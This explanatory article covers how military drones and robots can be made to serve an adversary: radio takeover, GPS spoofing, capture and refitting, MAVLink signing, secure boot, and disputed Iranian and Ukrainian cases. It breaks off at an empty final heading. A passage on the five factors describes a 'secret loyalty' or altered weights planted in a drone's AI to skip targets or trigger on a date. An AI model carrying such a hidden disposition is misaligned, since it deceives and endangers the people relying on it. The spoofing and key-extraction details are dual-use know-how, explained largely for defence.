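# How military drones and robots can be turned against their own side

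## What it means for a machine to change sides

Military drones are aircraft without a crew on board. Armies use them, along with uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, to watch an enemy, carry supplies and attack. Most armed drones follow a remote pilot's commands or a stored route, and a small number select their own targets. Any of these machines can change sides, which means that it comes to serve an adversary's purposes, whether through outside control, deception, reuse after capture or altered software.

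Human soldiers change sides by deciding to. Benedict Arnold, a general in the American War of Independence, defected to the British and led their troops against the Americans. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a secret MiG-25 fighter to Japan, where American specialists took it apart and studied it. In *Rogue One highlights an uncomfortable fact*, the roboticist Jonathan Roberts (2016) asked whether a military robot could defect too. His essay was inspired by a robot in a Star Wars film that is captured and reprogrammed by rebels.

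Roberts argues that once weapons became complicated machines, a country that wanted its rival's newest aircraft needed someone like Belenko to deliver it. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to persuade, but it depends on radio commands and on infrastructure such as GPS, so an adversary may be able to acquire one without a defector. His example is the American stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011, though American experts doubted Iran's account of how that happened. Roberts also wonders whether a future robot with a code of ethics might refuse an order or turn on its owner.

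The comparison with Arnold becomes strained here, because Arnold had an allegiance and gave it up. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said that the software in today's drones compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. Such a machine has no loyalty to abandon, and its side depends on its design and on whoever controls it.

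### Five things that fix a machine's side

Imagine a drone patrolling a river. Its own army holds the south bank and the enemy holds the north. An operator sends it orders by radio, and today's order is to search part of the north bank and attack any armoured vehicle there.

A drone carries out orders from whoever holds command authority, the power to give orders that the machine will accept. That power usually rests on keys, the secret numbers that protect messages between operator and aircraft. An enemy who obtains the keys can order the drone to attack the side that launched it, even though every part of the drone is working as its builders intended.

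The drone also steers by an estimate of its own position. Suppose a false signal shifts that estimate five kilometres to the north. The drone flies until the estimate matches the ordered coordinates, but it is actually five kilometres south of them, and a bomb meant for the enemy falls on the drone's own army. The operator still has command authority and gave a correct order, and the control station's map shows the drone at the ordered coordinates.

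A drone also has to identify itself to others. Armies use identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded signal to an unknown craft and treats a correct reply as proof that it is friendly. If the patrol drone's replies go wrong, gunners on the south bank may shoot down their own aircraft. An enemy drone may cross the river unharmed if it carries a copy of the replying equipment. In both cases the patrol drone flies as it did before, but people treat it, or its imitator, differently.

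The drone also needs its own way to recognise friendly forces, such as a list of their positions or software that sorts vehicles by appearance. If someone puts one of the army's own vehicle types in the hostile category, the drone may attack those vehicles even though its orders are genuine and its navigation is working perfectly.

The last element is the objective that the software pursues: what to search for, how to rank what it finds, and when to attack. Someone able to alter the software could make the drone ignore one kind of enemy vehicle, or behave normally until a chosen date. An undisclosed disposition that somebody deliberately puts into an AI model to advance one actor's interests is called a secret loyalty. The software that sets the objective can be separate from the airframe. The *Hindustan Times* article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that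 the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril is building for the US Air Force, has switched between two firms' autonomy programs in mid-flight. The objective may also be set by software outside the aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, from the research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the wider software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

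Any one of the five can change while the other four stay sound. When a drone answers every command promptly, its operator learns that the link works but very little about the drone's position data or its list of friends.

### Five outcomes that news reports confuse

Headlines about "hacked" or "hijacked" drones cover several different events. The table applies them to the patrol drone.

| Outcome | What happens to the patrol drone | Has it changed sides? |
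|---|---|---|
| Disabled | The enemy drowns out its radio signals and it crashes in the river. | No. Its owner has lost it and nobody has gained it. |
| Diverted | False position data send it somewhere its operator did not intend, but the enemy cannot give it orders. | Only if the enemy gains from where it goes, for instance because its bomb hits the south bank. |
| Taken over | The enemy gives it commands that it obeys. | Yes, for as long as the enemy keeps command. |
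| Captured and reused | The enemy recovers it, refits it and launches it again. | Yes. A captured drone in a laboratory or a museum yields knowledge, but it is not fighting for anyone. |
| Attacks its own side by mistake | Its software classifies a friendly vehicle as hostile. | No, unless an adversary brought the mistake about. |

Events in Kyiv in December 2026 show the difference between disrupting a drone and turning it against its own side. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that one electronic defence over the city blocked the satellite navigation of Russia's Shahed attack drones and another blocked their radio control. This left the drones to strike virtually "at random" on their own guidance, UNN reported in *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026). He added that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor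 redirect them, according to Stanovych (2026) in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*. Ukraine had spoiled the drones' aim, but it could not use any of them itself, and they were still exploding in Kyiv. It would be fair to call the drones "turned" if false signals had sent them back over Russian troops.

A friendly-fire error can look the same as sabotage from the outside. One expert interviewed by UNN warned that a system error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could lead a drone to endanger friendly forces. Investigators would have to examine the machine or its records to determine whether error or sabotage was the cause.

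### Links, position and software

A remotely piloted drone depends on its control link, which carries commands to the aircraft and usually returns video and flight data. The link is usually by radio, which an enemy can jam by drowning out the signal so that the drone cannot receive it. The *Hindustan Times* reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Both sides have looked for ways around this, including drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

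Replacing a drone's operator is harder than jamming the operator's signal, because the enemy has to defeat authentication, which people often confuse with encryption. Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Authentication lets the receiver check that a message comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has altered it. If the patrol drone encrypts its video but accepts unauthenticated commands, the enemy cannot watch the video but may still be able to fly the aircraft. If its commands are authenticated but unencrypted, the enemy can read them but cannot issue new ones. Designers also number or time-stamp messages so that the drone can reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

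Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. An error of one millionth of a second in a signal's travel time changes the distance by about 300 metres. Jamming blocks the signals, while spoofing supplies false ones that the receiver treats as real, so that it computes a wrong position without any sign of trouble.

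A drone that loses satellite signals can navigate by its internal instruments. Shaheds use an inertial system, a compass, an altimeter and other sensors, Beskrestnov explained in *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine*, on the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg. Errors then grow with distance. A one-degree heading error puts an aircraft about 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres. A newer Russian system, "Susanin", corrects this drift by comparing camera images of the ground with stored pictures. It works less well in bad weather or where the terrain no longer matches the pictures.

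Two kinds of stored data govern what the machine does. Firmware is the built-in software that runs the hardware, such as the motors, radio and sensors. Model weights are numbers that an AI model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to an image. Because no programmer writes the weights, nobody can find a rule such as "attack propane tanks" by reading them, as they could in ordinary code. A person who changes the weights can change what the drone attacks without altering the surrounding program.

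### How autonomous deployed weapons are

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who decides to attack. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the American definitions are based on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A fairly old weapon can therefore qualify. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters whose locations its users did not know at launch, as TechRadar notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

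In most uses of AI in the Ukraine war, a pilot picks the target and software only keeps the drone locked on it for the last seconds of flight, even if jamming cuts the link. Both armies now use this "last-mile" guidance routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry counted a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026, according to Defense Daily (*Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). The ministry says a human decides when to use the technology.

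In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters, small four-rotor drones, to the front with an AI "Terminator mode" switched on. Tom's Hardware reported his account in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. The drones cut their communications, leaving nobody with a video feed, then searched a set area and attacked what their software detected. Piloted drones that later inspected the area found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

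The account is plausible, but it rests on Kokhanovskyy's word alone. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and drones without a data link leave few logs or recordings to check, Small Wars Journal noted in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The deaths were inferred from what piloted drones found afterwards, and it is unclear how well the autonomous drones chose targets compared with human pilots, according to the Ukrainian agency UNIAN in *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, because he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack and is building a 64-drone interceptor battery, Small Wars Journal reported in *Line Crossed?* (2026).

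On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. In the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that near the station its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead. Investigators found no antennas on the drones from this and similar attacks, but they found Nvidia minicomputers containing terrain images for navigation and code that showed which objects the software would attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs.

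This evidence is better than the evidence for Chasiv Yar, but it comes largely from Ukrainian officials. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. People had chosen the petrol station, and the software could select only which part of it to hit.

By December such weapons had spread beyond a single city. Rob Lee, an analyst at the US Foreign Policy Research Institute, said Russia was sending AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans, its version of the Shahed, against Kyiv. Some of these drones operate fully autonomously and others mix remote and automatic control, according to OBOZ.UA's report of Lee's remarks, *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. Lee added that the drones' target recognition produces many false positives. Some drones that cannot identify a target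 because of jamming keep searching while their fuel lasts, Beskrestnov said in Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026).

### What autonomy protects and what it exposes

Roberts thought that truly autonomous robots, with no outside communications, should be immune to hacking once deployed. He was right about the radio link. An adversary cannot send forged orders to a machine that has no receiver, or spoof satellite navigation that it does not use. The lack of radio signals also helps to hide the drone's operator.

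But much of that argument depends on the words "once deployed". Before launch, somebody has to load the maps, model weights and target categories, and on a drone without a pilot no one is watching to catch a bad entry. As the radio becomes a less attractive target, adversaries have more reason to target the supplier, the technician and the person who prepares the update. The computers from Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted, so investigators could read them. Getting a drone to run altered files is harder than reading them, and a drone that authenticates its software before running it blocks much of this kind of tampering.

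A drone without a radio link can still be misled through its camera. If it navigates by landmarks and picks targets by shape, the enemy can mislead it with decoys or changed terrain, without transmitting anything, because the enemy controls part of what the camera sees.

An owner who gives up the connection to a drone also gives up the ability to stop a wrong attack. In January 2026 a Swedish test drone ranked several objects on a snow-covered range, selected an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive, without human help. Its developers still kept a pilot on standby and a continuous connection to the drone, TechRadar reports. The pilot could have used that connection to intervene, but in a war an enemy could also have jammed it or tried to take it over.

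## Taking command by radio or after capture

An enemy can try to take command of a drone by sending it orders by radio while it flies, or by capturing it and replacing the parts that control whose orders it accepts. Both methods depend on how an order reaches the motors.

### From the operator's laptop to the motor

Griffon Aerospace, an American company, builds a family of small propeller drones called Outlaw, which US forces use mainly as flying targets for air-defence practice. *Introducing Outlaw ER* (Chando, 2011), written by one of the company's engineers, describes the control system of one model, and many other small drones work in much the same way. The operator's laptop shows the route as a series of waypoints. When the operator moves a waypoint, the laptop sends a message through a communications module to a radio transmitter. The aircraft's radio receives the message and passes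 it to the autopilot, a computer weighing about 200 grams. The autopilot calculates the turn needed and sends electrical pulses to the servos, small motors that move the control surfaces. On a quadcopter, the autopilot's signals go to the circuits that set the speed of each propeller.

A servo turns to whatever angle the pulse sets and cannot check where the command came from, so any check on the sender has to happen before the autopilot acts. The safest arrangement is for the operator's station to add an authentication tag to each message and for the autopilot itself to verify the tag.

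Some systems check only that the two radios belong together. This blocks orders from any other radio, but an intruder who has broken into the laptop, or the network between it and the transmitter, can still send them. This weakness matters more when commands travel a long way. The Outlaw could also receive orders through a satellite link, which puts other companies' equipment between the operator and the aircraft.

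### MAVLink and its optional signature

Many small drones receive their commands in a format called MAVLink, which Lorenz Meier released in 2009. The popular open-source autopilot programs ArduPilot and PX4 both support it.

Version 1 of MAVLink has no authentication. Each message includes a number identifying the sender, but any transmitter can put any number there. Each message also ends with a checksum, a short value calculated from the contents that lets the receiver discard messages damaged by radio noise. The calculation method is public, so a forger can also produce a correct checksum.

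Version 2 offers an optional protection called signing. The operator's station and the drone share a 256-bit secret key. Before sending a message, the station feeds the key, the message and a timestamp into a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length. It attaches the first 48 bits of the result as a tag to the message, which signing leaves unencrypted. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Altering a single digit of the message changes the tag, and nobody can work out the new one without the key. The drone also rejects any message whose timestamp is no later than the last one it accepted on that link, which stops an attacker from replaying recorded orders.

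In the common autopilot programs, message signing is off by default. Busy units have reason to leave it off, because each aircraft needs the same key as its ground station, and if a mismatch turns up minutes before launch, the aircraft will not respond to its own crew. Signing also achieves little if the drone still accepts unsigned messages.

None of this shows how easily an enemy could take over a particular military drone. An army can run unsigned MAVLink over an encrypted radio that does its own authentication, and many aircraft do not use MAVLink. Chando's slides name a commercial autopilot, Piccolo, which has its own message format. The slides list the radio's frequency band and range but do not mention encryption or authentication.

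### Why attackers do not guess

A 48-bit tag is a string of 48 zeros and ones, so it has 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possible values. A forger without the key can do no better than guess, and each guess has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of being right.

A forger who sent 1,000 guesses a second, more than a small drone's command radio usually carries, would make 7.2 million guesses during a two-hour flight. With 2.8 × 10^14 possible tags, the chance that any guess succeeds is about 2.6 × 10^-8, or one in 39 million. At that rate, a success would take about 8,900 years on average. It would get only one command accepted, because the next message needs a different tag.

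The time needed to forge a command depends mostly on the length of the tag. A 16-bit tag has only 65,536 possible values, so the same forger would guess a correct one after about a minute.

The calculation also assumes that the key is random. If a technician typed a short password and the software turned it into a key, an eavesdropper could record one signed message and test likely passwords against it without transmitting anything.

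A sensible attacker looks for a drone whose owner never turned signing on, steals the key, or breaks into the ground station. The last is the hardest for the drone to resist, because malware on the operator's laptop can insert an order and have the laptop sign it, without copying the key. The drone then checks the tag, finds it correct and carries out the enemy's order.

Malware can infect the ground computers that support even a closely guarded drone fleet. In 2011 the magazine *Wired* reported malware on machines at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over other continents. The Air Force described it as a password-stealing program and said the systems that flew the aircraft were separate. Nobody has reported that it affected a flight.

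### Watching without commanding

Reports of "hacked" drones often involve someone who could see what a drone was doing but could not control it. The best-known case became public in December 2009, when newspapers reported that insurgents in Iraq had been intercepting video from Predators. The US military had discovered this in 2008, according to Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019). The Predators sent their video unencrypted, and the military probably did not finish encrypting all Predator and Reaper feeds until 2014.

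An insurgent with the video could learn that a Predator was watching a particular house, and leave. But the video travelled from the aircraft to the ground, so receiving it gave the insurgents no way to send commands to the aircraft.

Iranian commanders have treated controlling a drone and monitoring its intelligence as one ability. In February 2019 Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the aerospace force of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), said that seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq "were brought under our control" and that the IRGC had monitored their intelligence. The Iranian agency Fars News released video to support his claim. It shows a drone's view of buildings and people, then a drone making a rough landing, then an explosion destroying an overturned drone.

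Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, compared coordinates visible on the screen with satellite images and placed the scenes near Haditha in western Iraq. It used a crater at the crash site to date the footage to between June 2016 and August 2017, and a reader used more satellite images to narrow that to one week in July 2016. The aircraft was probably a Gray Eagle, a US Army drone. Bellingcat concluded that the footage was likely genuine but did not support the claim of control. An enemy controlling the Gray Eagle could have crashed it much harder or tried to fly it to Iranian-held territory. Bellingcat could not establish how the IRGC got the video but thought it might have come from an ally the United States had shared it with.

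A recent Ukrainian operation got further into the enemy's computers, but the hackers still could not control the drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus's cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* (2026), hackers from a group called Fenix broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel and gained access to systems that attack-drone operators used for monitoring. From at least mid-2025 until February 2026, they followed flight paths, read the operators' chats, and passed what they learned to Ukraine's defence forces.

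Euromaidan Press does not explain why the group could not steer the drones. The accounts probably gave access to monitoring screens and chat rooms, while commands to the drones went through other equipment. The whole story comes from InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group that supported the operation and had an interest in its reputation, but physical evidence supports some of it. The Russian software and chats contained data about drones in a particular serial-number series, and decoy drones from that series turned up in Poland. The tail of another washed ashore in Latvia. The group's admission that it could not steer a Shahed is also fairly believable, because claiming that it had would have improved its reputation.

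The hackers may have done more damage by watching than they could have by seizing a few aircraft. InformNapalm says Ukraine used what the hackers learned to intercept drones and to strike launch sites, command posts and positions of Rubikon, one of Russia's best drone units.

### Iran's claims to have seized American target drones

In the autumn of 2026 the IRGC repeatedly claimed to have taken command of American drones in flight. The drones were Outlaws, which the military calls MQM-170s.

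On 29 October the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said its electronic-warfare unit had taken over the guidance and control systems of a US MQM-170 drone in the western Strait of Hormuz and landed it intact (Libertad Digital, *Irán dice que ha capturado un dron estadounidense MQM-170 cerca de Ormuz*, 2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, denied that Iran had seized any aircraft. Its spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, dismissed the claim as lies, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên.

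A day later the IRGC's aerospace force, a separate branch, said it had brought down an MQM-170 over Qeshm Island. It was the second the IRGC had captured intact, according to Anews' *Iran claims it downed, captured US drone near Qeshm Island* (2026). On 16 November the navy announced another capture south of Qeshm. Naval Today (2026) reported that the navy called it the fourth MQM-170 its electronic-warfare and drone command had taken intact, and the eighth drone IRGC air defenders had taken intact around the strait. The United States had not commented on that claim when UA.News' *Iran says it captured a US drone in the Strait of Hormuz* appeared. Early on 17 November the IRGC claimed another MQM-170, which it called its ninth captured American drone, according to Yeni Şafak's *IRGC says it took control of drone*.

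An IRGC spokesman, Hossein Mohebbi, gave a different kind of total at a press conference, saying that seven MQM-170Cs had been brought down, several of them almost intact. Voice of Vienna's *Tehran Claims Catch of Seven US Drones Without Firing a Missile* took the figure from the Iranian agency Tasnim. These totals may not contradict one another, since some cover one branch and others the whole IRGC, and some include other types of drone. Nobody outside Iran can check them without a list of dates and serial numbers.

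Nearly all the coverage is based on IRGC statements carried by Iranian agencies. The wire services Reuters, AP and AFP appear not to have reported the MQM-170 captures. Details have also changed as outlets repeated the story. Voice of Vienna gives the aircraft a payload of up to 102 kilograms, but the manufacturer's description, Griffon Aerospace's *Outlaw G2*, lists that figure as the maximum take-off weight of the whole aircraft. The payload is 18 to 27 kilograms.

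Iran described the drone as a scout sent to find its air defences, and that part is plausible. Griffon Aerospace sells the MQM-170C as a low-cost target that can also carry cameras and other sensors. A target drone could provoke Iran's air defences into revealing information about themselves, according to TWZ's *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered* (2026). Tasnim's analysts similarly suggested that the cheap drone was bait while a larger one watched from a distance. If the Americans did use it this way, they expected to lose some and had little reason to spend money protecting the control link.

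The IRGC's main evidence for a takeover is that the drones landed undamaged. That evidence is weak, because the Outlaw can land on its own. The operator can set it to end its flight automatically if it loses GPS or its radio link, and can choose whether it then glides to a landing, stalls onto the ground or opens a parachute, according to *Griffon Aerospace MQM-170 Outlaw* (2008). The paper covers the older MQM-170A, but the MQM-170C inherited that model's radio and autopilot systems. Iranian jamming could therefore have brought an Outlaw down in one piece without the drone accepting any Iranian command. Engine failure followed by a glide could also have done so.

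An intact drone is weak evidence that it was taken over rather than jammed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a takeover would leave the drone intact nine times in ten, and that its own emergency landing after jamming would leave it intact six times in ten. Finding it intact then multiplies the odds of a takeover, as against jamming, by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who had put the chance of a takeover at 20 per cent beforehand should raise it to about 27 per cent.

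According to Libertad Digital, Tehran has published no technical details that anyone could verify and has not shown how it took control. Much better evidence would be a flight log showing the autopilot accepting orders that no American station had sent, or an uncut recording of the aircraft turning several times at an observer's request. The IRGC did say that data from the first drone showed a launch from the southern side of the Gulf, but reading a drone's memory requires only having the drone, not controlling it in flight.

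The claim is technically possible. The Israeli firm D-Fend Solutions sells equipment that takes over certain commercial drones by radio and lands them, so the technique works against weakly protected links. An inexpensive target drone run from a laptop could have such a link. No public evidence shows that Iranian operators flew any of these aircraft. Whether Iran holds one at all is also disputed, since the two governments contradict each other about the October capture.

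### Drones taken from the water

Iran also claimed to have captured two American underwater drones in September 2026. There is better evidence this time that it captured them, but less reason to think it took control of them.

A broken submarine drifting near the surface can be captured with a boat and a rope, without an electronic attack. On 8 September the IRGC showed pictures of a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre uncrewed submarine made by Anduril. A Pentagon spokesperson said an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier and carried no classified sonar or radar (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, Reuters). Reuters could not verify Iran's version. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, then acknowledged the loss and said the company had designed the craft for places where capture is "an expected possibility" (Binnie, *Anduril confirms Iran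 captured UUV*).

The IRGC announced its second capture on 27 September, identifying it as a REMUS 600, an underwater drone that maps the seabed and looks for mines. It attributed the capture to "intelligence and electronic warfare". World Israel News reported in *Iran shows off newly-captured US underwater drone* (2026) that Iranian media broadcast footage of a captured vehicle. Mohebbi later called the drone a Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish, according to Gulf News' *IRGC repeats US drone seizure claim in Strait of Hormuz*. The two names are consistent, because the Kingfish is the US Navy's version of the REMUS 600.

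This time the United States denied the capture. Hawkins said that American forces had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets", according to The Tribune's *"Clearly desperate": US military refutes Iran's claim of seizing underwater drone*. The denial is somewhat credible because the same command had admitted losing a drone less than three weeks before. But "operational" might not cover a vehicle that had already broken down or that the navy had written off. Thanh Niên later applied the Pentagon's remark about a malfunction to the REMUS 600, but it was about the Dive-LD.

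Electronic warfare is an odd explanation for this capture. The REMUS 600 mostly works without constant contact with an operator and uses GPS only when it surfaces, according to Mehr News Agency's *آنچه باید از شناور آمریکایی «REMUS 600» بدانید*. Radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so an enemy could hardly steer it by radio while it was submerged. Jamming or false signals might confuse it on the surface, but a crew could simply lift it out of the water there.

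Iran has seized uncrewed American boats before, without needing to take command of them. In August 2022 an IRGC ship got a tow line onto a Saildrone, an uncrewed American surveillance boat, but released it under pressure from US Navy forces. Several days later an Iranian frigate pulled two more out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

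If Iran does hold the REMUS 600, its specialists may learn a good deal from it. Mehr News Agency says they could study its mission memory, recorded routes, sonar data, search pattern, navigation settings and software configuration. These could reveal where the US Navy has been looking for mines. Captors can also copy a machine, as Iran did when it developed drones inspired by the American RQ-170 that crash-landed there in 2011. IISS (2026), a London defence institute, says the circumstances of that landing have not been fully explained.

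### Giving a captured machine a new owner

Capturing a drone removes most of the difficulty of forging orders to it. The captor can replace the radio with one paired to the captor's transmitter. If the autopilot checks tags, the captor can try to install firmware with a new key. If the processor rejects the new firmware, the captor can replace the whole autopilot. The wings, motors and explosive charge work with any autopilot that sends the right signals, and drone workshops stock spare autopilots for small quadcopters. The refitted drone still looks like its first owner's, which is why officials warn of staged attacks with captured drones.

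Secure boot defends a drone against altered firmware. The manufacturer digitally signs its firmware with a private key, which it keeps, and stores the matching public key in drone memory that nobody can rewrite. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so a captor who reads it out of the drone still cannot sign new firmware. When the drone powers up, a small permanent program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way until the flight program starts.

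Secure boot protects the original processor, but a captor with a spare autopilot can replace it. Secure boot is therefore most useful on expensive machines whose sensors, engines and weapons work only with the original computer. On a cheap quadcopter, the captor may need only a replacement part and an afternoon's work to get around it.

The keys stored in a captured drone can be more useful to an enemy than the drone itself. MAVLink signing uses the same secret key to sign and verify messages, so an enemy who extracts the key can command that drone. If a unit has loaded one key into all its aircraft to save time, the enemy can also send valid orders to the others still flying, until the owner revokes the key. If each aircraft has its own key, the extracted key works only on the captured drone.

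Key erasure is meant to destroy the drone's secret keys before a captor can read them. The drone can hold its keys in memory that goes blank when the power fails, or wipe them after a set time without contact. To protect against tampering, manufacturers add switches that detect an opened case, surround the chips with hard resin, and permanently disable the test connectors. A specialist laboratory may still get past these measures, but a field workshop will find it difficult.

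Each measure can also lock out the rightful owner. A hard landing may trip a tamper switch, and a drone that wipes its keys after an hour of jamming will not accept commands from its own crew when the jamming stops. Technicians near the front want to swap boards between damaged aircraft, but tamper protection prevents this. Many cheap weapons therefore go without it, and the minicomputers from Zaporizhzhia were not even encrypted. Luckey gave no details of how the Dive-LD protects its software or keys, though a manufacturer that expects its vehicles to be captured has a strong reason to leave little of value on board.

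### Reports of malware in Ukrainian drones

A drone's first owner might also prepare it to resist reuse after capture. In April 2025 several Western outlets reported that Ukraine had begun putting malware into its small attack drones. Some versions supposedly damaged the USB port or stopped captors from installing new firmware. Others supposedly let Ukrainians regain control of a drone that Russians had repaired and flown, or locate its new operator.

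All of these reports rest on one video that circulated on social media. It appeared to come from the Russian side, but nobody established who made it or when. Ukraine did not confirm the programme, and no independent laboratory published an examination of an infected drone. The video could be a real warning from one Russian technician to others, or a Ukrainian invention meant to discourage reuse.

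Of the described effects, blocking new firmware is easy to believe, because secure boot does the same thing for ordinary commercial reasons. Retaking a drone in flight would be much harder, because the hidden code would have to survive the captor's repairs and the Ukrainians would need a radio channel that still reached it. A Russian technician who replaced both the autopilot and the radio would probably remove the malware too.

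A captor who keeps the old board faces another danger. A technician normally connects the board to a laptop to study or reload it, and malware on the board might infect that laptop. If the unit also uses the laptop to prepare its own drones, the captured drone's original owner could gain a way into the captor's ground equipment. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but a careful workshop would have to keep a separate computer for captured drones and check each one before flying it, and even a false rumour of malware could create that extra work.

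## Diverting a machine by falsifying its position

An enemy who has neither a drone's keys nor the drone itself may still be able to change where it flies. Most drones correct their course with satellite signals, and civil GPS, unlike the military version, is neither encrypted nor authenticated, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. An attacker who imitates those signals gives the drone a false position rather than orders, and the autopilot, though working correctly, steers from that position.

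### From signal timing to a wrong course

A satellite receiver solves for its three coordinates and its clock error together. For each satellite *i* it has one equation:

ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error, which is the same for every satellite. The receiver starts from a guess and adjusts it until the calculated distances match the measured ones.

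If a spoofer delays every signal equally, only b changes, and the receiver still computes the correct position but gets the time wrong. To move the computed position, the spoofer must change the timing of each satellite's signal by a different amount. For a shift of 300 metres east, the signal from a satellite low in the east must arrive a microsecond early and one from low in the west a microsecond late, while one from directly overhead hardly changes. If the false signals are consistent with one another, a single solution fits them all and the receiver detects no error.

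Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a transmitter much closer to the drone can easily overpower them. A careful spoofer begins with signals that match the real ones, makes them slightly stronger so that the receiver follows them, then gradually changes their timing.

Suppose a drone is flying north at 50 metres a second, and false signals make its computed position slide east by 2 metres a second. The autopilot steers slightly west to cancel the apparent drift. This keeps the computed position on the planned line, but the drone moves west at 2 metres a second. After 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, it has flown 90 kilometres and is 3.6 kilometres off course. Its heading error is about 2.3 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 2/50.

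A compass might not expose the diversion, because a drone in a light crosswind also has to point its nose a couple of degrees away from its route. The autopilot can therefore attribute the odd heading to wind.

### The Texas demonstrations

In June 2012, the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, directed by Todd Humphreys, tested its spoofer at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long, of a type suited to police work. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how the drone hovered about 18 metres above the sand while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

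The receiver locked onto the false signals at once. When they indicated movement in one direction, the helicopter moved in the opposite direction to hold its computed position, so it dropped when they indicated a climb. A safety pilot took manual control just before it hit the ground, Inside GNSS reported.

The Hornet Mini dropped even though it measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. Its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its height between altimeter readings, and this was enough to bring it down. A second instrument protects a drone only if the software keeps the false data out of the calculation entirely.

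The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that GPS spoofing could commandeer a drone. "Commandeer" is a strong word for the short-term control of the helicopter's movement in three dimensions that the team achieved in tests at White Sands and in Texas. The team did not send flight commands, take over the radio link, steer the helicopter along a long route to a chosen landing place, or test military GPS.

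Steering an aircraft by spoofing is difficult because the attacker has to take over part of the autopilot's work. An autopilot normally moves the aircraft, measures the result and corrects any error. Once the measurements are false, the attacker has to track the aircraft's real position to within metres, adjust the signals to suit, and predict how the autopilot will react and where it is trying to go. According to Shepard and his co-authors, it is not difficult to crash an aircraft with a spoofer, but it is difficult to control one precisely.

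*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) defined "capture" as gaining the ability to eventually set the drone's estimates of its own position and speed. This is narrower than setting its real position and speed, and the paper's field test produced only rudimentary control before the drone crashed.

In 2013, Humphreys's team also tried the gradual method at sea, spoofing the GPS of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean with the owner's permission. The yacht left its course while the chart display on the bridge showed it following a straight line. This kind of attack works better on a slow vessel on a long, steady route than on a hovering helicopter, because small errors have time to add up.

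### The RQ-170 dispute

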